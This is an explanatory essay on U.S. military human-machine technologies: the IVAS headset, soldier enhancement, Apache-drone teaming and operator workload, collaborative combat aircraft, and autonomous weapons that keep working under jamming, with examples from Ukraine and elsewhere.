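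The IVAS headset failed partly because it had to outperform night-vision goggles that soldiers already trusted, while also doing several other jobs. The Army made matters worse by buying it too early. In December 2020 the Pentagon let the Army buy up to 10,000 headsets, on condition that it fix known problems before fielding them. Tests in March 2022 showed that the main deficiencies remained, but the Army began accepting headsets that August anyway. In *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), Congress's audit agency, GAO, puts the cost of the programme at $1.8 billion and says nearly 10,000 headsets will go into storage. GAO blames a system that rewards the Pentagon for committing money quickly, whereas successful companies hold back their largest investments until a basic version works.

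A later version, IVAS 1.2, may have solved some of these problems. The Army told Task & Purpose that more than 400 prototypes had improved reliability and low-light vision enough, but would have cost too much to produce in quantity. No operational test confirmed the improvement. According to DOT&E's later report, also titled *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, the Army approved the transfer of Microsoft's contract to the defence company Anduril in April 2025, cancelled a test due that month and ended the programme.

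Its replacement is Soldier Borne Mission Command. In September 2025 Anduril announced a $159 million contract to develop prototypes, and a startup called Rivet announced one for $195 million (DefenseScoop, *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command*, 2025). Both companies have tried to make the display easier to wear. Anduril worked with Meta and Oakley on glasses that weigh about 110 grams. It also says it cut some tasks from 21 button presses to two.

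Night vision remains difficult. Anduril's first design lowers a bar of sensors over the glasses after dark, but Anduril executive Quay Barnett said after a trial with Army Rangers that this was not the right solution. The next version will put a digital night-vision display closer to the eye, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). Tests should begin in early 2027, and the Army could choose a design for production in fiscal 2028. In August 2026 Anduril was still waiting for permission to release the Rangers' comments, so the public account of the trial came from the manufacturer.

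Rivet, a startup developing smart glasses for soldiers, had delivered 70 prototypes by October 2026. Terrill (2026), in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, reports that its chief executive, Dave Marra, wants a soldier to command an AI agent that would command robots and drones. The glasses would then do more than inform the soldier, because the agent would make some of the decisions about how to use the robots and drones.

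### Hard cases

Work's distinction between assistance and enhancement depended on whether a technology altered the body. One could also ask whether the effect can be undone, or whether the technology restores a normal ability or adds a new one.

| | Alters the body? | How long does it last? | What does it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | No | Until removed | Adds night vision and information |
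| Stimulant | Yes | Hours | Restores alertness lost to fatigue |
| Laser eye surgery | Yes | Usually for good | Mostly restores normal sight |
| Brain interface worn on the head | Not if it only reads signals | Until removed | Adds a way to control machines |
| Brain implant for paralysis | Yes | Until it fails or surgeons remove it | Restores lost abilities, but may add others |

By Work's test, the American military was already enhancing people. It offered laser eye surgery, and the Air Force had for decades given some pilots amphetamines, known as "go pills", for long missions. The pills served much the same purpose as the genetic change that Work found frightening. In the early 2000s DARPA also ran a programme, Continuous Assisted Performance, to find ways to keep soldiers alert for up to seven days without sleep.

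The pills became controversial in April 2002, when an American F-16 pilot mistook Canadian troops training in Afghanistan for attackers and bombed them, killing four. Lawyers for the pilot and his flight leader argued that the pills might have impaired the two men's judgment, but the Air Force rejected that explanation. The centaur model relies on human judgment, which a drug that keeps a pilot awake does not necessarily preserve.

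An implant that assists a patient can also enhance her. In 2012 surgeons in Pittsburgh placed electrodes in the brain of Jan Scheuermann, who had lost the use of her arms and legs, so that she could move a robotic arm. DARPA funded the research, and its director disclosed in 2015 that Scheuermann had also used the implant to fly a simulated F-35. The arm restored an ability she had lost, but flying an aircraft by thought is an ability most people have never had.

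DARPA tried to give healthy troops a similar ability without surgery. In 2018 it announced Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology, or N3, a programme to develop interfaces that could both read signals from the brain and send them to it. Possible uses included controlling drones and defending computer networks. DARPA chose six teams in 2019. Some worked on devices that would stay entirely outside the body and read the brain with light, sound or electricity. Others proposed "minutely invasive" methods, such as sending tiny magnetic particles into the brain to act as relays.

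A team led by Rice University planned to alter brain cells genetically so that they would respond to magnetic fields. By 2022 its researchers could switch on a magnetic field and make modified fruit flies spread their wings within a second. That is far from enabling a soldier to direct a drone, and N3 has led to no publicly known military equipment. But within three years of Work saying that the United States was not pursuing genetic modification of soldiers, N3 took Pentagon research across the line he had drawn between assisting soldiers and enhancing them, though DARPA was funding experiments and had no plan to issue the results to troops.

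### Consent, reversal and care after service

Soldiers cannot refuse a treatment as freely as civilian patients can. The Air Force's consent form described go pills as voluntary, but a commander could judge a pilot who declined them unfit for a mission. American law generally requires a service member's consent to an unapproved drug unless the president waives it. In 2004 a federal judge stopped compulsory anthrax vaccination because regulators had not properly approved the vaccine for that use. After regulators approved it, the military made it compulsory again for some troops. Approval can therefore show that a treatment is safe enough to offer without ensuring that soldiers can freely refuse it.

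Reversibility matters because new military technology often disappoints. The Army could put 10,000 headsets in a warehouse, but not 10,000 implants already inside soldiers. A soldier can also take off a hacked headset. Atherton (2018), in *Soldiers will inevitably put devices in their bodies. Then what?*, warns that the Pentagon will need extensive cybersecurity for devices inside people. Soldiers who felt sick in IVAS did not always recover as soon as they took it off, but they could stop using it.

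An implant would also outlast a military career. Veterans might need repairs, software updates or surgery for decades, and someone would have to decide whether they could keep an ability that the military had paid for. The company that made the device might go out of business before then. When the American firm Second Sight ran into financial trouble, it stopped supporting the retinal implants of hundreds of people who had been blind, and some were left with devices that no longer worked.

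Supporters of enhancement can reply that refusing it may lead to deaths. A tired pilot may crash, and a drug that slowed bleeding could keep a wounded soldier alive until help arrived. Militaries already change soldiers' immune systems with compulsory vaccines, because disease has killed so many troops. If a treatment is safe and works, it seems perverse to let soldiers die in order to keep their bodies unaltered.

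This is a good argument for particular treatments, but it does not justify enhancement in general. It depends on evidence that the treatment saves lives and that a less intrusive measure, such as a second crew or more rest, would not work as well. IVAS was supposed to make soldiers more lethal, but they hit fewer targets with it. The same mistake with an irreversible treatment would do lasting harm to the people who agreed to test it. The fear of falling behind rivals is a weaker reason. An enemy's enhancement is worth copying only if it works, and American officials have published no evidence that one does.

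### Why the category drew so little attention

Assisted operations received the least attention of the five categories, even from Work. In the Department of Defense transcript of the Reagan Forum, he spends only a few sentences on them, one of them about a robot. He later visited the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing in Ohio and praised a wearable device that helps rescuers track the vital signs of wounded troops. But ExecutiveGov's report on the visit lists only the other four categories in its summary of the Third Offset.

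The main reason was probably the Third Offset's intended scale. It aimed to deter China and Russia by improving whole battle networks, while a headset mostly helps a squad. Work admitted at CNAS that the Pentagon had spent less time on "the last tactical mile", where infantry fight, than on how to break into a defended region. At Brookings he said biology might eventually prove more important than anyone expected, but AI and autonomy had to come first.

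Assisting soldiers also raised few of the objections that people had to autonomous weapons, because a display or an exoskeleton does not choose whom to kill. Enhancement would have been more contentious, but Work had excluded it from the programme. British defence planners later gave human augmentation more sustained attention.

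## How do crewed and uncrewed aircraft fight as a team?

Human-machine combat teaming, the fourth category on Work's list, was already in use when he described it in 2015. He gave the example of the Army pairing its Apache attack helicopter with the Gray Eagle, a drone that carries cameras, a laser and missiles. The Army also flew Apaches with the Shadow, a smaller and cheaper drone. It called this manned-unmanned teaming, the services' term for operations in which a crewed vehicle receives data from uncrewed ones or controls them.

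The pairing filled a gap left by the Kiowa Warrior, a scout helicopter that the Army was retiring. Kiowa crews had to fly close to the enemy to find targets. The Army decided to use drones for this scouting, according to an executive at the Gray Eagle's manufacturer in Army Times' *Army's multidomain battle brings manned-unmanned teaming to the fore* (2017).

### Five levels of control

Militaries use five levels of interoperability to describe how much control a crew has over a drone. FAS's *Interoperability Levels* lists them on a briefing slide.

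| Level | What the helicopter crew can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's data indirectly, for example through its ground station |
| 2 | Receive video and other data directly from the drone |
| 3 | Also control its payload, such as the camera or laser |
| 4 | Also steer the drone in flight |
| 5 | Also launch and recover it |

European Security & Defence's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2019) adds a "Level-X", for one crewed aircraft that controls several drones.

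The newest Apache, the AH-64E, can use levels 2 to 4. Soldiers at a ground station launch, land and usually fly the drone. *Apache-UAV teaming combines 'best capabilities of man, machine'* (Vergun, 2014) explains that a pilot takes over by plotting a route on a cockpit display and asking the ground operator for level 4 control. Once the operator agrees, the pilot can send the drone along the route and point its camera at a map reference, then go back to operating the helicopter. Pilots could also fire the drone's missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Ed Vedder, whose battalion was the first to demonstrate the pairing, said his pilots were comfortable with it after eight hours in a simulator and four hours of live training. But they usually left the flying to the ground operators, who were good at it.

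### One engagement

*Developing and Evaluating Performance Measures for Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (Stewart, Dean and colleagues, 2014) describes an example from the kind of war the Army was then fighting. Two armed helicopters and a drone are searching a road for people planting bombs. The drone's camera picks up three men digging beside the road and a truck containing explosives. The drone's crew identifies the target, reports it and points a laser at it. One helicopter then fires a Hellfire missile, which homes in on the reflected laser light, while the other helicopter's crew checks that no friendly troops are in the line of fire.

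The drone has made none of these decisions. Four people in the helicopters and a crew on the ground have worked together to use one uncrewed aircraft. The team's hardest problems were also human. When Stewart and colleagues asked 19 experienced drone operators and helicopter pilots to assess a list of skills, nearly all agreed that the team should confirm hostile intent before using lethal force. Only 42 percent thought it relevant to judge the drone crew on how it prioritised targets, and some said prioritising them was not the drone crew's responsibility. Stewart and colleagues concluded that the most important skill might be communication between team members.

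Crews found other ways to use the pairing. Pilots told Vergun that an Apache could hide behind a mountain and fire over it at targets the drones had found, or wait on the ground until there was something to attack. One pilot had used three drones to locate a target for Air Force jets. Van Riper (2014) reports in *Apache Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capability* that the Army had used two versions of the data link in Afghanistan. In a 2013 test, an Apache crew watched video from a Gray Eagle more than 100 kilometres away and directed artillery onto the target without leaving its assembly area.

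### Did the pairing work?

The best evidence in its favour comes from a 2012 test in the California desert. Five new Apaches and five older ones flew 28 missions against a mock enemy, some with a Gray Eagle in support. DOT&E found that the new helicopters, when they had useful live video from the drone, spotted and attacked targets from farther away than the older ones and succeeded in more missions. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the drone from the effect of a better helicopter. The crews received video reliably but had trouble taking and keeping control of the drone's sensor, so the test supports level 2 better than the higher levels.

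Seven years later the link was still unreliable. DOT&E judged in 2019 that teaming had limited effectiveness in tests of two versions of the AH-64E. Sharing video required several organisations to agree on exact technical details before each mission. An upgrade meant to give crews more control over drones did not always connect, and was no better than the older system when it did. The newest Apaches still succeeded in more missions than their predecessors, partly because they had better sensors of their own.

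Another concern was whether crews could handle the extra work. Durbin and Hicks (2009), in *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment*, had ten Apache pilots fly in a simulator and rate their workload on a scale where the Army's maximum acceptable score was 6. The gunners, who controlled the drone, rated their workload 2.6 on average and estimated 3.0 for similar missions without it. The drone gave them another sensor to manage, but its view from above made targets easier to find.

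Expert observers rated the gunners' workload higher than the crews did, at 4.9, perhaps because they could see mistakes that the crews had missed. Gunners sometimes ignored radio calls or let the helicopter's own sight drift, and some asked for level 4 control and then were too busy to take it. An eye tracker showed that they spent 49 percent of their time looking at the drone's video and 14 percent looking at the display for the helicopter's own sight. In the one mission flown without a drone for comparison, the share for the helicopter's display was 78 percent. The workload was acceptable, but gunners gave the drone much of the attention they would otherwise have given to their own sensors.

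### What the Army kept

Between 2024 and 2026 the Army gave up much of its equipment for teaming but kept the idea. In February 2024 it cancelled a new armed scout helicopter, citing lessons about reconnaissance from the war in Ukraine, and announced that it would retire the Shadow. In May 2025 it decided to retire its older Apaches, the AH-64Ds, and to stop buying the Gray Eagle, which its leaders called obsolete. It also decided to remove one air cavalry squadron from each active aviation brigade. These squadrons had combined Apaches with Shadows.

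The AH-64E survived, and when another brigade received the helicopter that autumn, the Army still promoted teaming as its "most revolutionary feature," according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Army AH-64E V6 Apaches Validated in Massive Counter-Drone Drill* (2025). In 2026 an Apache launched a small drone during an Army experiment. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army launches air-launched effect drone from AH-64E Apache helicopter* warns that crews will depend heavily on a good interface if they are expected to manage such drones while fighting and surviving.

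Some tests made the helicopter look less necessary. The U.S. Army's *Aerial MUM-T reaches new heights at DPG* describes an Apache pilot using a Shadow's laser to mark a target for a missile fired by a Gray Eagle. The Apache was there only to control the drones. *Accelerating Drone Dominance with Rapid Test and Evaluation* (Barnett, 2026) presents a proof of concept in which an Apache in a hangar in Alabama took control of a Gray Eagle that had taken off in Utah, and the team fired a missile. A ground station could have done the same. A crewed helicopter adds most when it is close enough to use its own weapons, or when an enemy has jammed the drone's link to a distant ground station.

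### From remote control to a loyal wingman

Even at level 4, someone has to direct where a Gray Eagle flies. A loyal wingman, by contrast, is a drone that flies itself alongside a crewed aircraft and takes tasks from that aircraft's pilot. The pilot might assign it an area to search, and its software would choose the route, avoid other aircraft and react to what it found.

In March 2015, Scharre thought it was already technically possible for one person to command several aircraft, and he blamed the delay on a cultural assumption that each aircraft needed its own pilot. He noted that the Air Force flew its Predator and Reaper drones by stick and rudder but directed the larger Global Hawk with a keyboard and mouse.

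The next step was Kaminski's idea, which Work had passed on to Breaking Defense, that a pilot could direct four wingmen by turning "six knobs." The idea is appealing because the pilot has so little to do. Each knob has a few fixed settings, so the pilot chooses a task and leaves the wingman to work out how to perform it. In a demonstration over Nevada in October 2025, the pilot of an F-22 fighter used a cockpit tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone made by General Atomics.

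DARPA had tested the same principle from the ground in its CODE programme. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex engineering work, military drones had needed at least one operator each, but in CODE one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without communications or GPS.

### How many wingmen can one pilot manage?

Researchers estimate this with a figure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it before leaving it alone again. (They prefer the term "interaction effort", because much of the work happens in the operator's head and is hard to time.) Then

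fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If each uncrewed wingman can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the pilot's attention, the pilot can attend to four others in those 120 seconds and so manage five in total.

That upper limit assumes an operator with nothing else to do. Five wingmen needing 30 seconds each fill the whole 150-second cycle, so each takes 20 percent of the operator's time. Kaminski's four would leave a fighter pilot 20 percent for flying, watching for threats and using the fighter's own weapons. A pilot who needed half the time for those tasks could manage two wingmen.

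Combat also changes the numbers in the formula. Neglect time falls as the task becomes more complex, so a wingman surrounded by moving threats will need new instructions sooner than one on an empty patrol route. People may also intervene before they have to. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how long simulated robots could run unattended, then found that users left them alone for much less time. Some users saw a robot heading into a dead end and redirected it early. Others did not trust the robots to handle small problems and gave them shorter tasks.

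Interaction time tends to grow with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. A knob makes only the last step much easier. Poor displays make the other steps take longer. *FleetScape* (2026), which tests a new way to control groups of drones, notes that operators often have to piece the situation together from separate camera feeds, data panels and maps. If combat halved the neglect time to 60 seconds and raised the interaction time to 45, the estimate would fall from five to just over two, even for an operator who isn't also flying an aircraft.

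The formula also ignores the time that machines spend waiting. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) argues that these waits matter because they could cause the whole system to fail. Student slides on that research, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), distinguish the time a drone waits in a queue while the operator helps others from the time it waits because the operator has not yet realized that something has changed. If all five wingmen in the example needed help at once, the last would wait two minutes for its turn. Cummings and Mitchell found that the second kind of wait reduced the number of drones a person could handle by 36 percent, even in a highly automated system where operators dealt only with exceptions. A reduction of that size would turn five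 drones into about three.

Better software can raise fan-out again by lengthening the neglect time. This is a clear gain for a drone that only takes photographs, but it means an armed drone does more of its work, possibly including choosing targets, while nobody is watching it.

### From Skyborg to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force developed the software and the aircraft partly in separate programmes. Skyborg, run by its research laboratory, aimed to produce autonomy software that could run on different types of drone. The software first flew in April 2021 on a small jet drone made by Kratos, and two months later on the larger MQ-20.

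The XQ-58 Valkyrie, another Kratos drone, was designed to be cheap enough to risk losing. It first flew in March 2019. Two years later it released a small drone from its weapons bay, and in July 2023 AI software flew it for three hours. Other trials tested AI in dogfights. Early price targets were $2 million to $3 million each, but in 2022 the Marine Corps agreed to pay $15.5 million for two with sensors and other equipment.

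The Air Force built on these experiments to buy aircraft through the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. In 2024 it chose General Atomics, whose aircraft became the YFQ-42A, and Anduril, whose Fury became the YFQ-44A, to build prototypes. Both first flew in the second half of 2025. Anduril said that nobody steered its aircraft with a stick and throttle, even on the first flight.

The Air Force bought the mission autonomy, the software that decides how to carry out a tactical task, separately from the airframe so that it could replace one without the other. RTX's Collins Aerospace and the startup Shield AI supplied the first versions of the software. In June 2026, the Air Force awarded contracts for both the aircraft and the software, according to *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026). It selected six companies for mission autonomy, according to *Air Force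 Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* (Ryan, 2026), and a competition over the autonomy system was continuing, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*.

Production began quickly. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by the end of July the first Fury built in Ohio had left Anduril's production line and General Atomics was making the FQ-42A. On 2 December, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported that the General Atomics aircraft had fired an air-to-air missile. This is important progress because a wingman that cannot shoot is limited to scouting, jamming and drawing fire. It is harder to test whether a pilot in a crowded fight can direct several such aircraft well.

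The planned number of drones has moved up and down. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, used a planning figure of 1,000, or two for each of 500 crewed fighters. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the September 2026 target of at least 500 as an increase on other recent plans. To help meet it, General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*). Kendall expected each drone to cost between a quarter and a third as much as an F-35, or roughly $25 million to $30 million. At that price, 500 would cost $12.5 billion to $15 billion, and commanders might be less willing to lose one than to lose a Valkyrie.

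Air Force officials have said that a person will authorise the use of weapons. Evertiq's *US Air Force awards GA-ASI production contract for FQ-42A CCA* (2026) calls the aircraft "semi-autonomous", but the word can describe how an aircraft flies as well as how it chooses targets. Directive 3000.09 is concerned with targeting. Depending on its instructions, the same CCA could be a semi-autonomous weapon on one mission and an autonomous weapon on the next, with no visible difference from the outside.

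### When teaming becomes supervision

Ryseff doubts that much of this is teaming in a useful sense. Ryseff notes that players in war games often used CCAs as decoys and jammers, or had them switch on radars that would attract enemy fire. Keeping pilots out of danger this way is valuable, but it gives a human's task to a machine instead of combining what each does best.

The centaur metaphor also fits less well as machines are added. In 2015, Breaking Defense noted that giving its F-35 centaur a group of drones would produce "one human leading a robotic herd". DARPA's OFFSET programme planned for teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. *GURU* cites field studies from the programme in which one person could supervise 100 robots, though the measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

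That person also needed help from others, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by one of the OFFSET teams, lists five human roles in running a swarm. The operator turned the mission plan into tactics and advised a commander. A "swarm health engineer" could investigate faults and command individual robots, and two other groups handled logistics and maintenance. Some of this work was needed only because the robots had short battery life and the tests had strict safety rules. The operator dealt mainly with the swarm as a whole and relied on a colleague when a single robot needed attention.

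What the machines are doing matters more than how many there are, so no particular ratio turns a human teammate into a supervisor. A pilot could send out ten decoys and hardly think about them again, while two armed wingmen might require several difficult judgments. A better test is whether the person knows why a particular machine is attacking a particular target. The Apache crew on the bomb-planters' road knew because people had found, identified and marked the target, whereas an operator with 100 armed robots could usually say only which rule they were following.

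An armed team could reach that point with very few machines. Suppose four wingmen each find a target at the same moment, and the pilot needs 30 seconds to check each one. The pilot would not get to the fourth target for 90 seconds, by which time it may have escaped or opened fire. The pilot could accept the delay, approve the shots without checking the targets, or authorise a whole class of targets in advance, as one of Kaminski's six instructions did. Authorising a class in advance would turn each wingman into an autonomous weapon.

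## Why build weapons that can act without a communications link?

A pilot can direct wingmen only while the radio link to them is intact. Work's fifth category, network-enabled autonomous weapons, covers munitions that share data over a network and keep working when jamming or a cyberattack cuts it.

In December 2015 Work told the CNAS audience that Russian forces in eastern Ukraine had jammed GPS signals, causing Ukrainian drones to fall from the sky. They had also jammed the fuses that set off artillery shells, turning the shells into duds. Work said every weapon would now need protection against cyberattack, much as engineers had shielded equipment against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion during the Cold War.

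His example, the Small Diameter Bomb that would work without GPS, addresses the easier part of the problem. GPS only gives a bomb its position, and a bomb that can work out its position some other way still flies to coordinates that a person chose. Losing a control link is harder to deal with, because the person at the other end may not have chosen a target yet.

Strategic Study India's *Work* (2016) reports that Work, speaking to a Navy forum, put both problems in one category, "advanced autonomous and high-speed weapons". Some of the weapons he praised did not choose targets. His examples of the Third Offset that day included the SM-6, an air-defence missile that the Navy had adapted to hit ships, and a plan to adapt Army rocket artillery for the same purpose.

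### One missile, from launch to impact

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is a better example of the category, although its development began under a 2009 contract, years before the Third Offset. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research wanted a missile that relied less on surveillance aircraft, network links and GPS. An attack on a warship would go roughly like this:

1. Planners choose the ship and give the missile a route to a point near where they expect the ship to be.
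2. A bomber or fighter launches the missile from beyond the reach of the ship's defences. A GPS receiver built to resist jamming keeps it on its route. While the data link works, the aircraft can send updates on the target, as a B-1B bomber did in a test reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine.
3. The enemy jams the link. The missile flies on with the last information it received.
4. Near the expected position, a radio-frequency sensor searches for the ship, and the missile checks what it finds against a library of targets.
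5. An infrared seeker picks the exact point to hit, according to DOT&E.

Tests have covered the missile's ability to find and hit a target better than its response to jamming. In DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013), the missile followed a planned route, switched to autonomous guidance about halfway, then found and hit a moving 260-foot target ship with an inert warhead. DARPA did not mention any jamming. The Navy fielded a newer version in November 2023, eight months before dedicated operational testing began. DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1* found that this version could hit a target, but only in benign conditions. More realistic threats had appeared only in simulations, and there was too little data to judge how the missile would perform in combat.

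The fourth step is the hardest, because the ship keeps moving. Half an hour after the last report, a ship travelling at 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its reported position, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the area is four times as large. The longer the missile flies without an update, the more likely it is to come across other ships before it finds its target.

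The Navy calls the missile's guidance "semi-autonomous" in NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, and the Pentagon's definition can cover that label. It counts a homing munition that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures to make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the selected target. The label therefore depends partly on where and when a crew fires. It fits an attack on a lone warship in the open ocean based on a report a few minutes old, but is much harder to defend in a busy strait when the report is an hour old.

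### The case for autonomy and the alternatives

The argument for these weapons is that the enemy will jam communications, a remotely controlled weapon will then fail, and a weapon that can finish the task alone will still be useful.

The first premise is well supported. Jamming has been routine in Ukraine, and CSIS points out that terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth can also cut a link. Whether the other two premises hold depends on the target and on what else a military could do.

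A weapon aimed at a fixed target, such as a power station, needs no operator after launch. Russia's long-range campaign relies heavily on this method, using Shahed-type drones that mostly fly to coordinates programmed in advance. In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 of them at Ukrainian cities, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. The method fails against targets that move, such as ships and mobile launchers. It also can't correct an error in the target record, as the cruise missile strike on the school in Minab showed.

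An alternative to autonomy is a link that is harder to jam. Both sides in Ukraine fly some small drones on optical fibre, which unwinds from a spool behind the drone and carries the video and the pilot's commands. Radio jamming cannot affect it. For short-range attacks, fibre largely refutes the premise that a remotely controlled weapon cannot survive jamming. But the spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and each drone still needs a pilot. A long-range missile would need a different link, such as a satellite connection with a jam-resistant antenna. Keeping a pilot in control also keeps a weapon outside Directive 3000.09, which exempts manually guided munitions, including those guided by wire.

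A weapon could be programmed to return or self-destruct when its link fails. This option does the most to prevent an attack on the wrong target, and it might save a reusable drone. A missile cannot return, so its users would lose the weapon without making the attack. An enemy who knew about the rule could also defend a target by jamming the link. The Pentagon does not demand this much caution. Its directive says that reducing the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

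A commander can limit where and for how long a weapon searches, for example to one stretch of sea for 20 minutes. These limits reduce the number of things it could hit by mistake, but the weapon still acts alone within them. They work best where there are few civilians and the commander has recent information.

The case for autonomy is therefore strongest for attacking moving military targets that are beyond the reach of a fibre-optic cable and far from civilians. Even then, the case is mainly for a weapon that can finish an attack a person has already chosen. A weapon that finds a new target on its own may also be militarily useful, but its users can no longer say that a person chose what it hit.

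### Finishing an attack or choosing a new one

The difference depends on what the weapon does after the link fails. The last column applies the Pentagon's 2023 definitions.

| After losing the link, the weapon | Who chose the target? | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Flies to programmed coordinates | A person, before launch | Semi-autonomous |
| Follows a vehicle the operator marked on a screen | A person, during the flight | Semi-autonomous |
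| Looks for one particular ship near its expected position | A person, but the weapon must recognise it | Semi-autonomous if other ships are unlikely to be in view |
| Searches an area for any tank | The weapon | Autonomous |

Just Security describes a case that falls between the last two rows. A reconnaissance aircraft spots a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later, the formation has scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

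A tank driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 13 kilometres away by then. Unless the drones had tracked each tank continuously, they would have no reliable way to tell it from another of the same model. A person had approved an attack on a specific target group, the original formation, rather than on a type of target, so drones that attacked any matching tank would be choosing targets for themselves.

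The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons carried on or built into uncrewed platforms. They had to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they could attack only targets or target groups that an authorised person had already selected. The Federation of American Scientists noted when the directive appeared that the directive also listed jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure.

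The 2023 version still lists those causes but drops the rule. Its definitions have much the same effect. A drone that begins choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so the whole system loses its semi-autonomous status and normally needs approval from senior officials. But engineers no longer have a plain instruction. They have to infer the limit from a definition, which is easier to interpret loosely when the target is a scattered formation.

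The Department of Defense also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further instructions from an operator. A weapon without a link cannot receive instructions, so it must end the attack. But losing the link does not by itself require a weapon to stop while it is still within those limits.

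### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest test of these ideas. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands a month. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target using video from a camera in the drone's nose. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one cause, along with gunfire, technical faults and pilot error.

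A drone's radio link is often least reliable in the last few hundred metres before the target. Armoured vehicles may carry their own jammers, so interference grows stronger as the drone approaches. The drone also drops low to attack, and hills or buildings can then block its signal. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software on the drone follows that shape in the camera image and steers towards it even if the pilot loses the video feed.

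Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS analysis, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance of this kind raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A unit needs an average of nearly seven drones per hit at a 15 percent success rate, but fewer than one and a half at 75 percent. CSIS says a single FPV attack occupies three to six people, including the pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and the commander who approves the attack. If the estimate is right, terminal guidance saves a great deal of labour as well as drones.

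The gain is probably smaller for a good crew. Jakub Jajcay, who served with an FPV unit in Ukraine, kept his own records and reported in 2025 that 43 percent of its sorties hit the intended target. A 75 percent success rate would be less than twice that. Neither set of figures comes from a trial in which the same crews attacked similar targets with and without the software, and crews may save their guided drones for targets that suit them. Terminal guidance very likely improves accuracy under jamming, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

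The ability to operate without a communications link does not protect a drone from gunfire, interceptors or nets. Ukraine's air force reports that it stops most of the Shahed-type drones Russia launches, many of them by shooting them down. Many FPV drones are caught in the nets that both sides hang over roads.

With terminal guidance, the pilot still chooses the target but may lose the chance to change it. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. The F-15E crew over Serbia recognised the church only 12 seconds before impact. An FPV pilot who lost the video feed 20 seconds before impact would never have seen the steeple and could not have called off the attack.

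Ukraine used a similar combination in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when small drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators still selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal and use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. If an operator marks one bomber, the drone only has to reach it. A drone assigned a row of parked aircraft also selects which to hit, and the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon would probably allow that too.

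### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

Russia has probably gone furthest. In February 2025 it deployed the V2U, a loitering munition, which is a drone that searches an area and then dives on a target. Ukrainian military intelligence called the V2U autonomous, and it reportedly uses AI to find, choose and attack targets without any contact with an operator. The agency examined captured drones, so its account deserves some weight. But a drone's hardware and software show what it can do, and it is harder to establish afterwards whether the drone or a person chose the target in a particular attack.

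A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that attacked convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says an operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

CSIS judged in July 2026 that nobody had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that the V2U came closest. Yet later in the same analysis, CSIS states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. This may be partly because CSIS sets a high standard for end-to-end autonomy, in which a person gives the weapon a goal and the weapon plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and decides how to strike it.

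The Israeli Harpy arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s. It searches for radar transmissions and dives on their source, which requires no modern AI because the radar's own signal reveals its position. No weapon has yet been confirmed to find and attack targets on its own when they don't reveal themselves this way. Narrower functions, such as target recognition and help with navigation, are already routine in Ukraine.

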